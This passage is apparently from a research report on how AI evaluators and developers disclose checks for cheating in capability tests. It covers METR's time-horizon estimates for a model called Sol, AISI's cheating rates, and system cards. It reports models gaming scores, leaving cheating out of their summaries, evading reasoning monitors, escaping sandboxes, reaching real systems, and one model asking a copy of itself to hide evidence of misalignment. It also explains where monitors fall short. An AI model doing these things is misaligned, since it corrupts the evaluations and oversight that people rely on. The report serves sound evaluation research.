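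Other weaknesses in the method have smaller effects. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post by ErnestScribbler (2026) on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical spread between people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, whereas the treatment of cheating moved Sol's by a factor of more than 20.

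The effect was much smaller for GPT-5.4, which METR added to its public chart in April. Disqualifying the cheating cut its horizon from 13 hours to 6. Both figures are below 16 hours, so METR could measure the model either way.

METR had been dealing with the problem for at least a year by then. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which it published in June 2025, described "increasingly clear examples" of models cheating on its tasks to get impossibly high scores.

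### What METR concluded about self-improvement

METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development and did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on the time horizon. This evidence suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

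METR doesn't say whether anyone had checked those other scores for cheating. That may not matter much for METR's conclusion that Sol fell short of the threshold, because undetected cheating would make Sol look more capable than it was. Errors that make a score too low, such as a poor test set-up, would be more worrying.

The trend is weaker evidence because a threshold test exists partly to detect a model that jumps ahead of the trend, and the trend can't rule out such a jump. The trend is steadier than any one model's horizon, though. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

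Later results support METR's judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. METR measured this on a newer suite with longer tasks, so the comparison is rough. Still, if a later OpenAI model can complete tasks of about 40 hours, the estimate of more than 270 hours for Sol was almost certainly far too high, and the estimate of 71 hours probably was too.

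### What is missing from the disclosure

METR published its definition of cheating, two examples, its standard treatment, which counts cheating as failure, and the results of two alternatives. Readers who disagree with the standard treatment can see how much it changes the score. This disclosure meets much of the fourth level of the five-level scale, and it is much more than CAISI provided in its evaluations of Chinese models.

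The most obvious omission is the cheating rate. METR says only that it was the highest it had detected in a public model with its ReAct harness, a basic set-up in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, so the rate could be 5% of runs or 40%. METR also doesn't say how many tasks were affected. It is unclear whether its "cheating attempts" include runs that would have failed anyway. Its definition requires the cheating to improve performance, which suggests that such runs are excluded. If they are included, counting them all as successes would raise the highest estimate further.

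METR describes its detection method on a separate page about its time horizon evaluations in general. METR flags possible reward hacks with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, then several people review the flagged runs and decide which to rescore. This procedure is reasonable, but METR doesn't say how closely it was followed for Sol or how many unflagged transcripts people read. METR did have access to Sol's raw chain of thought, the model's unedited written reasoning, which should make openly planned shortcuts easier to find.

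METR gives no recall figure either, and a time horizon is very sensitive to recall. In the worked example, if the evaluator misses two of the eight cheating runs, both on 64-hour tasks, and counts the other six as failures, the horizon is about 15 hours instead of 8. If the evaluator misses four, all on 64-hour tasks, the horizon is 32 hours. Sol's 11.3 hours could be too high because METR missed some cheating, or too low because Sol could have done some of the work honestly. METR's confidence interval does not show which error is larger.

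METR found Sol's fairly overt misbehaviour reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it and would presumably also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. According to METR, the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. But recall matters here too, because OpenAI and METR can't tell from the cases they caught how many they missed.

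METR says it may become more worried if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models might have learned to evade detection. Similarly, a fall in the cheating rate from one model to the next could mean that the newer model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. An evaluator would need to test its checks on well-disguised examples of cheating to have much chance of telling which.

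By September, METR had not added Sol to its public chart, which is consistent with its policy of publishing only estimates it can stand behind. METR also warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record. But someone who looks only at the chart won't learn that METR tested Sol and could not get a reliable number because of cheating.

### How METR has reported other recent models

METR does not always disclose this much. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 (2026), published seventeen days before the Sol report, tested Anthropic's model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before. An evaluator should check successes like these for shortcuts, but METR doesn't mention doing so. It gives no time horizon, but concludes that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

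METR has since relied less on its standard suite. Its September 1, 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1 rests mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a few tests itself. If cheating inflated any of the 212 scores, METR would have depended on Anthropic to find it.

Three weeks later, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with ten business days of access. It said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. In November, METR's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) described that model as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this mainly on information from Anthropic and the model's performance on one task, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as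 possible. Because the assessment relied so heavily on one task, readers need to know whether anyone examined those runs.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time horizons on November 20. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate beyond the data, and that extrapolation was a large part of the difficulty in measuring Sol.

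Some of the open-ended tasks also have no automatic scorer to exploit. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged the designs and found none useful. A model could still mislead a human judge, for instance by making a weak design sound convincing, but it couldn't cheat by reading a hidden answer file. Human judging is slow, though, so evaluators can't easily do it for a thousand runs.

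### The developer's right to review the text

METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post before METR could publish it. METR had accepted the same terms for its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's website states that it also receives model access and tokens from several developers, including OpenAI.

METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was for confidential information and intellectual property, not for approving conclusions about risk. It says the review led to no changes in its conclusions or tone, and no other changes that it considered problematic. The published text supports this account, since OpenAI approved a post reporting that its model cheated at a record rate and concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI therefore seems unlikely to have removed the missing cheating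 rate.

OpenAI was more permissive in practice than it legally had to be, and could have stopped METR from sharing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR pointed this out itself and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". An integrity disclosure under such terms depends partly on the developer's goodwill, and a developer would most want to hold back the results that would embarrass it.

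Anthropic's terms for the three autumn reports were different. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for Anthropic's system card. METR could refuse to approve a version it disagreed with, but readers can't see what Anthropic changed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was done under a better arrangement. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted heavily, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

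An evaluator could handle a confidential cheating check in the same way, by saying that it had removed the details of an exploit and saying whether the corrected score depended on them. The arrangement also left METR free to disagree with the company publicly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

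## The UK institute's assurance that its published results are clean

METR disclosed how cheating affected its result for one model, while AISI has made a single statement covering all its published capability evaluations. In its July 2026 post on cheating, AISI said that it manually reviews transcripts from these evaluations to make sure cheating has not inflated the results. It also said that, to the best of its knowledge, no model had successfully cheated in the results it reports.

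This assurance matters because AISI helps governments prepare by tracking how fast models' hacking ability is growing. It also works with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of 8 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. If the newest models had cheated undetected more than older ones, part of this apparent acceleration would be false.

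### What the assurance leaves open

AISI defines successful cheating as cheating that has "not been caught". Taken literally, its assurance can hardly be wrong, because AISI can't know about cheating it didn't catch. Presumably AISI means that it corrected its scores for every case it did catch. That is a real commitment, but AISI doesn't say whether it counted the affected runs as failures, dropped them or repeated them. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much that choice can matter.

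AISI's staff can hardly read every transcript. If a quarter of the 6,390 transcripts in its early exercise ran to 80,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need more than four years of full-time work to read those alone. So AISI probably reads a selection, perhaps the successes on hard tasks or the runs its software flags. Its wording could describe a strong check, such as reading every success on the hardest tasks, or a weak one, such as reading 20 random transcripts.

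It would help to know who the reviewers are, because someone who designed a task knows the intended solution and can spot a shortcut quickly. Someone less familiar with the task may mistake an unusual but legitimate attack for cheating, or cheating for a legitimate attack. If two people read the same transcripts, how often they disagreed would show how difficult these judgements are.

The assurance covers every published capability evaluation, and AISI also tests models on chemistry and biology, but the evidence in the post comes only from cyber tests. The post's subtitle says AISI found cheating "in all of our capability evaluations", whereas AISI's list of blog posts describes the same study as covering "cyber capability evaluations", which matches the data. A chemistry test may have no flag to steal, so a reviewer would have to look for other kinds of cheating, such as a model finding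 the answer in a published paper. AISI doesn't describe how it reviews its chemistry and biology tests.

AISI promised to return later in the post to what its claim "can and cannot guarantee", but it never does so directly. In the nearest passage, AISI says that it can often detect cheating today by combining manual review with its scanner, and that these methods may become less effective. The word "often" makes this claim much weaker than the assurance sounds.

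### How AISI measured attempted cheating

The study behind the post tested five models on breaking into a simulated system and finding a flag, within rules about what they could attack and how. AISI counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule, and the model takes it to reach the goal by a route the task should not permit. Nobody prompted the models to cheat.

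This definition leaves out some illegitimate successes. For example, it might not cover the server crashes in CAISI's tests, because the server was a legitimate target and CAISI only added its warning against crashing it afterwards. An evaluator using this definition could truthfully report no cheating and still publish a score that is too high.

AISI's scanner read each run's reasoning and actions, and labelled both the run as a whole and the individual actions. AISI revised the scanner several times to reduce false alarms. It also tested the scanner on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how many cases it missed. AISI had already done this work but didn't publish the estimate, so readers don't know the scanner's recall.

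The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating | Notable methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% | Attacking other systems, searching the internet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% | The same, with the most internet searching of the five |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% | Attacking other systems, searching the internet |
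| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% | Getting around sandbox restrictions |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% | Getting around sandbox restrictions, various other violations |

AISI calls these rates lower bounds because the scanner may have missed some cases. If it caught only half of all cases, GPT-5.4's real rate would be 28%. But the rates are lower bounds only if false alarms are rare, and AISI doesn't give a false alarm rate either.

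Some of the differences between models may be due to chance. GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 runs out of 475, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 17%, and the rates for the other two OpenAI models fall inside it. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is too large to be due to chance if AISI ran both models a similar number of times. Repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same outcome, though, so the real uncertainty is larger than this interval.

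AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable. It thinks the way developers train a model, including the training meant to make it behave as intended, matters more than raw ability. The gap between the two companies fits this explanation, but five models from two companies are not much evidence. The detected rate would also stay flat if more capable models cheated more and hid it better. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so its scanner may have missed more cheating by those two models.

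The common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target (including the one the model was running on), and probing the evaluation software to see if it would leak the answer. Models often tried several of these, sometimes within one run. In one case, a model continued its attempts outside the test environment because its task was faulty and impossible to solve. It did no damage, and AISI has since tightened its security.

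These rates count attempts to cheat, so GPT-5.4's 67 cheating runs could have changed its score by anywhere from zero to 14 percentage points. To support its assurance, AISI would need to say how many of the 67 runs the scoring program had counted as successes and what happened to those runs.

### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

The easiest way to look for cheating is to ask the model. AISI tried this and found that models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they admitted to an action, they often presented it as allowed.

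AISI thinks some of these models may have misunderstood the rules. A model that believes it was allowed to search for solutions will truthfully answer no when someone asks if it did anything prohibited, so its honesty doesn't help much. Evaluators could instead ask a factual question, such as whether the model looked for a write-up online, but they would still have to check the answer against the transcript.

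Reading the model's written reasoning works better, but it still misses a lot. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because it adjusts how much reasoning it writes, if any, for each action. Sol did write reasoning, but in 40% of cases that reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action. A check that relied only on reasoning could therefore have caught at most 13% of Opus 4.7's detected cases and 60% of Sol's. The true shares are probably lower, because cheating that leaves no trace in the reasoning is harder for a scanner to find and is therefore likely to be underrepresented among the detected cases.

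When a model's reasoning mentions cheating, it can be very good evidence that the model understood it was working under restrictions. AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then go ahead with it. In one run, Sol questioned whether using a certain interface would break the rules, then chose a different prohibited action. The absence of such a passage shows very little, so METR's access to Sol's full reasoning also gives readers only limited reassurance.

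### How a good check goes out of date

A developer can make its models' reasoning less informative without meaning to. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

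If those are shares of all the shortcuts taken, a check that read only the reasoning could have caught at most 89% of them before the accident and at most 64% after it. The evaluator would have seen far fewer flagged cases and could easily have concluded that the model had become much more honest. Google uses the accident to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. An outside evaluator usually can't confirm that a developer has avoided this mistake, so a recall figure measured on one model may be wrong for the next.

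Models may also have less need to write down their reasoning, which AISI studied in work published on December 2, 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out any working, solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Copying an answer from a website takes much less thought than solving a 40-minute problem, so a model with this ability could plausibly copy one without writing anything about it first.

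*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the paper behind these findings, reports that many of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published the same day, says the "efficacy and limits" of many monitoring techniques "are poorly understood". This work is mainly about monitoring agents while people are using them. Someone checking a test result has more time than a live monitor, and also has the intended solution and several attempts at the same task to compare. The recall of integrity checks may therefore fall more slowly, but AISI has not published the figures that would show whether it does.

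AISI has also changed its tests since it gave the assurance. AISI (2026) identified an incident in July in which models in its cyber tests took unsanctioned actions outside the evaluation. This doesn't contradict the assurance, which is about scores, not how models behaved, but it led AISI to pause its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that before resuming, it tightened internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments.

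These changes affect cheating as well as security. Tighter limits on internet access can lower scores by blocking both walkthroughs and legitimate research. With live monitoring, the evaluator also has to decide whether a run that the monitor stops halfway counts as a failure. A reader who compares an AISI score from spring 2026 with one from November needs to know about these differences, and a general statement from July can't provide that information.

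### Reports on individual models

AISI's April report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, doesn't mention checking for cheating. It does give other details, including the number of runs, the token limits and several reasons why AISI's simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones, such as the absence of active defenders.

The report has two main results. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

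The network result depends heavily on those three complete runs. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, so most of the lead over Opus 4.6 would disappear without the three complete ones. AISI concluded from this result that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network. The claim of a first complete attack would fail only if all three runs were illegitimate, which seems unlikely, but even one or two illegitimate runs would lower the completion rate considerably.

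The expert-task score is harder to judge. AISI averaged five runs per task, but its report doesn't give the number of expert tasks, so it isn't clear how much a loophole in one task could have raised the 73% score. The July study later found that the same model attempted to cheat in 7.8% of its cyber runs. Neither publication says whether any of those attempts were among the successes AISI reported in April.

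The April report came out three months before the general assurance, so AISI could not have cited the assurance in it. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 two days after the assurance, but it doesn't mention a transcript check either. It is also unclear whether AISI's promise of manual review covers the runs that CAISI carried out.

AISI is well placed to do better. According to its list of posts, it has released two open-source tools for examining transcripts, Inspect Scout and Transect. Transect helps evaluators decide which parts of an agent's work to investigate closely. AISI also wants to influence what developers do. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and would rather contribute its expertise to shared standards. Developers have more reason to follow a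 practice that AISI visibly follows itself. For Mythos Preview's network result, AISI could have disclosed its checks in one sentence saying who had read the three complete runs and what they found.

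## What developers' system cards say

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026) mainly covers Sol, the model that METR and AISI both caught cheating, so it is a good place to look for integrity disclosures. It also covers two smaller models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI rated all three High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement.

The capability chapter contains results from 18 tests that OpenAI ran itself and summaries of work by four outside evaluators. For three of the 18 tests, OpenAI describes using a language model to judge whether successes were valid. It doesn't say for any of them that a person read the transcripts to look for cheating, how many successes anyone rejected, or what the score would have been without the rejections.

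### The GPT-5.6 card, test by test

The last column uses the five-level scale, on which 1 is silence and 3 is a description of the method.

| Test | Disclosure about invalid successes | Page | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four question-and-answer biology tests | Two of the four used unpublished material | 35–41 | 1 |
| Three biological design tests | The protein test used a "proprietary, non-contaminated dataset" | 42–44 | 1 |
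| Capture-the-flag challenges | None | 46–47 | 1 |
| CVE-Bench | None | 48 | 1 |
| VulnLMP (finding new flaws in real software) | The strongest evidence includes "verifier-owned proof of impact" | 49 | 1 for transcripts, but a strong check of the result |
| ExploitBench | Instrumented software verifies each step | 50 | 1 for transcripts, but a check of the result |
| ExploitGym | A judge confirms that the exploit "used the intended vulnerability" | 51 | Part of 3 |
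| SEC-bench Pro | A judge labels each submission "verified, unsure, or invalid" | 52 | Part of 3 |
| Research debugging | None | 57 | 1 |
| KernelGen 1P and NanoGPT | A list of invalid shortcuts, but no method for finding them | 58, 60 | 1 |
| PostTrainBench Lite | A judge gives "a reward of 0 to trials classified as cheating" | 63 | Part of 3 |
| MLE-Bench Revised | None | 64 | 1 |

A rating of 1 means only that OpenAI did not disclose a check, and its staff may well have done one. Two months later, OpenAI disclosed in GPT-6 Astra's card that its staff had read transcripts from that model's run of the protein test.

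The lack of disclosure matters more for some of these tests than for others. A model answering written questions has few ways to cheat unless it can search the web, and OpenAI doesn't say whether Sol could do so on the four question-and-answer tests. Cheating could much more easily have inflated the capture-the-flag score. OpenAI selected 63 publicly available challenges that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had rarely solved, and Sol scored 96.7%. Such challenges often have published walkthroughs, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the test machine could reach the internet. Sol might also have solved some challenges from memory, if walkthroughs were published after the earlier model's training data ended but before Sol's did.

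For CVE-Bench, OpenAI doesn't say whether it looked for loopholes like those CAISI found in CAISI's own version of the benchmark. OpenAI ran 34 tasks from version 1.0, so a loophole in one task that worked every time would add almost 3 percentage points to the score. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.6 models as only slightly better than earlier ones on this test, so a single loophole might affect the comparison.

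In VulnLMP, by contrast, a transcript check would add less. The model spends days looking for new flaws in widely used software, including browsers, and nobody has written a walkthrough for an unknown flaw. OpenAI also treats a crash as only a lead, and wants stronger evidence that someone else can reproduce and that the verifying program controls. This rule would have excluded the server crashes in CAISI's tests. Sol found credible leads but did not produce a complete working attack, which OpenAI counted as evidence against rating it Critical.

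ExploitBench also checks results, but it uses known flaws. Instrumented software confirms which of 16 steps towards a full attack the model has reached, but not where the model got the method. The score combines the successes from five attempts at each flaw, so one illegitimate success counts in full. If each attempt has a 5% chance of falsely earning a particular step, the chance of this happening at least once in five attempts is 23%.

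The three tests with a judge come closest to an integrity disclosure. OpenAI doesn't say whether the judges read whole transcripts or only the finished work, or how often they make mistakes. For SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser engines, it also doesn't say whether an "unsure" submission counts as a success. The ExploitGym score leaves out the successes that the judge rejected. OpenAI presumably knows how many runs captured a flag before the judge ruled on them, so it could publish the uncorrected score with almost no extra work.

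PostTrainBench Lite shows why the number of rejections matters. The tested model gets five hours and one processor to improve a small open-source language model on a target benchmark. It scores 0 if the small model doesn't improve and 1 if the small model matches a professionally tuned version. Suppose a model could score 0.6 on each of the 12 tasks without cheating, but cheats on three. Scoring those three as zero lowers its average to 0.45. OpenAI used this test and four others to help decide that no GPT-5.6 model had reached High for AI self-improvement. For that decision, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, and readers can't tell how many zeros for cheating the score includes.

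OpenAI already publishes scores with and without a correction for refusals. For one of its biology tests, which has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that people rarely write down, it reports the ordinary score and the score with every refusal counted as correct. GPT-5.4 got 65% on the ordinary count and 83.8% with refusals counted as correct. The indicative threshold is 80%, so whether the model reaches it depends on how refusals are counted. The same chart could also show scores with and without a correction for cheating.

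OpenAI's summaries of outside evaluators' work have similar gaps. Irregular gave Sol 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting new flaws in current products, and Sol solved 19. As with VulnLMP, a working attack on a real product is good evidence in itself. SecureBio's ReproBAIT test is easier to cheat on. An agent has to reproduce biological AI models from published papers, and it might download the original code or model if the test doesn't prevent it. A version of Sol without biological safeguards scored 85%, compared with 82% for GPT-5.5. A few such shortcuts could produce a difference that small, and OpenAI's summary doesn't mention whether SecureBio looked for them.

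### What a leak could have done to the protein test

The leak OpenAI found in the Astra transcripts could have greatly affected a threshold decision. In each task, the model sees five candidate proteins that software predicts will bind to a target, and has to identify the ones that really do. According to the GPT-5.6 card, exactly one of the five binds, and OpenAI doesn't tell the model this. The test has an indicative threshold of 30% for the Critical level in biology.

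A model that inferred there was only one binder could pick a candidate at random and be right a fifth of the time. OpenAI counts a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, so four independent guesses would solve 59% of the tasks (1 − 0.8⁴). That is almost double the threshold and requires no knowledge of biology. Without inferring the number of binders, a model guessing among all 31 possible selections would solve only about 12%.

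Sol solved 7.6%, so it almost certainly wasn't making systematic use of the leak, if the leak existed when OpenAI tested it. The low score is therefore reassuring even without transcripts. A score of 40% would have been much harder to interpret, because it could have come from a real advance in protein design or from the leak through a variable name. OpenAI would have had to read the transcripts to find out which.

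### Chapters about a model's tendency to cheat

OpenAI discloses a lot about cheating elsewhere in the GPT-5.6 card, but as a fact about the model's behaviour. In AISI's hacking tests, reported on page 54, Sol scored 95% on expert-level tasks and completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. Thirteen pages later, in a section on whether models undermine safeguards, OpenAI reports that Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of AISI's cyber samples.

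OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the seven complete attacks included an attempt to cheat. If every run had a 12% chance of including one, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one of the seven did. Most attempts to cheat probably fail, so AISI's conclusion that Sol can attack small, weakly defended networks would probably still hold. But readers shouldn't have to work this out when AISI could have told OpenAI whether any of the seven were affected.

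The cheating rate is also uncertain because the published figures conflict. The card gives GPT-5.5 a rate of 15%, which is higher than Sol's. The Decoder's figures, taken from AISI's own post that same month, show a lower rate for GPT-5.5 (11.4%) than for Sol (12.6%). AISI may have used different runs or a later version of its scanner.

AISI also gave Sol machine learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores, to see how it would behave when given a reason to cheat. Sol sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it expected. It often played down or left out its cheating in the final summary for the user, even though it had described its actions as cheating in its private reasoning. OpenAI ran a somewhat similar test, MLE-Bench Revised, which has 72 machine learning problems from public competitions. OpenAI describes no check for cheating on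 this test.

OpenAI has a suitable scanner. It used an older model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to search Sol's reasoning for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. The scanner also rated, from 0 to 100, how badly this appeared to undermine the test. OpenAI compares tests with a lot of metagaming to contaminated ones, and warns that metagaming may threaten a test of programming ability more directly than some tests of behaviour. But it published results only for a suite of alignment tests, simulated deployment and training data. Running the scanner on the dangerous capability tests too would have given readers a rough integrity check, though only of Sol's written reasoning.

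OpenAI's summary of METR's evaluation leaves out all three time horizon estimates, so only readers who follow the link to METR (2026) will learn how much the treatment of cheating changed the result. The summary does give METR's definition of cheating, mention the unusually high rate, and explain that METR did not consider the time horizon robust. OpenAI's suggestion that Sol cheated because training had made it more persistent and better at following instructions may be right, but it doesn't help readers decide how capable Sol is.

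OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when the task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. The contents list of the Astra system card includes, in the alignment chapter, a similar-sounding test in which the model has to leave a planted target alone while it works on hard ExploitGym problems. The 0% result is encouraging about Astra's behaviour, but it can't replace a check of Astra's scores, because a model can cheat without going beyond its authorised target.

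*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card published on November 17, in which OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biology and AI self-improvement. No model OpenAI had previously released externally had reached High for self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's findings, the model was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Both changes would tend to lower the recall of a transcript check, so readers need a recall figure more for this model than for its predecessors.

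OpenAI has also made some of its tests harder to cheat on. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. Using unpublished results gives strong protection against walkthroughs and memorised answers, but it would not protect against an answer left in the test environment, as happened in the protein test.

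### Anthropic, Google, xAI and others

Anthropic describes in considerable detail how it reads transcripts from behavioural tests. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for examining the model's internal workings reviewed each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 on how far the model had recognised that it was in a test and let this shape its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or higher, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

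A scale with a stated cut-off and figures for earlier models would cover much of the third and fourth levels of disclosure for a capability score, but these transcripts come from tests of how the model behaves. The dangerous capability results are elsewhere in the card, with biology in section 2.2 and cybersecurity in chapter 3, according to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

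cheema makes a criticism of these figures that applies equally well to cheating rates. Anthropic reports how often the model's awareness of being tested shaped its choices, but offers little or no estimate of how much this changed its behaviour, or in which direction. AISI's 12% has the same limitation.

Anthropic also monitors its evaluations. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has sections on offline monitoring and on sandboxing during training and evaluations, in an appendix to its assessment of the danger from misaligned models. The same monitoring could supply much of the evidence for an integrity disclosure, since it involves reviewing records of test runs, but a monitor looking for sabotage would need different instructions to detect a copied answer.

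Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model and that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. If those safeguards blocked part of a hacking test, Fable's score would understate what Mythos can do, so a system card for the two should also specify which version earned each score.

Google DeepMind puts full results in safety reports and a summary in each model card. This is sensible for long technical material, but people who read only the summary won't see an integrity disclosure that appears only in the longer report. One sentence in the model card would be enough to tell them that a score had been corrected and by how much.

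Google's way of assessing cyber risk also makes a false success harder to trace. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind assesses how much a model could reduce the cost of a high-impact attack. It worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step in several real examples, then considered how much AI might lower those costs. If a model illegitimately passes a test of one step, the error can carry over into a judgement about the cost of a whole attack, where readers have no percentage to correct. In its account of the training accident with Gemini 4 Argon, Google doesn't say whether anyone checked a particular score.

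xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, has separate sections on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cybersecurity, and on harmful manipulation. xAI promises to describe its methods and results for each, which would be the natural place to disclose transcript checks. Automated AI research isn't one of the three capabilities. For that risk, a rule requiring developers to explain how they checked their scores would have no effect unless they also had to run a test.

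Z.ai, a Chinese developer, disclosed that it had restricted GLM-5.3 to essential websites on ExploitBench. OpenAI published nothing as specific about internet access in its capture-the-flag test of Sol.

In 2025, the differences between developers were more basic. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven companies had published about their models as of that summer. For biological and chemical risks, it gave this picture of three of them:

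| Model | Level of detail | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | High | More than ten evaluations over 16 pages, with human and AI baselines |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Moderate | Quantitative results, with AI baselines and some human ones |
| DeepSeek R1 | None | Nothing |

These entries record how much a developer tested and how fully it reported the results. A developer could do well on both even if nobody had checked its scores for cheating. In the November edition, the Future of Life Institute gave more detail on the methods behind cyber tests. One entry describes eight challenges covering four skills, such as reconnaissance and avoiding detection, and lists the tools the model had, the benchmarks and the performance baselines. These details help readers interpret a score, but they don't show whether the model cheated to get it.

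### How evaluators noticed runs that reached real systems

In 2026, several evaluators disclosed that models had acted on real outside systems during tests. These incidents are a hard test of transcript review because the records contained the evidence and someone had a strong reason to find it.

In AISI's case, a security alert revealed the problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol triggered the alert in AISI's infrastructure during an impossible task, when it used non-sensitive credentials to run code on an external service. This is probably the faulty-task case from AISI's July post. An alert can reveal a problem immediately, while a transcript may go unread for days or weeks, or may never be read.

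But security alerts catch only some kinds of cheating. Sol attracted attention because AISI's infrastructure flagged something it did as suspicious. A model that finds a walkthrough using permitted web access, or reads an answer from a file in its own environment, would not normally trigger an alert. A lack of alerts is therefore weak evidence that the scores are sound.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake left the test set-up connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt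 at concealment.

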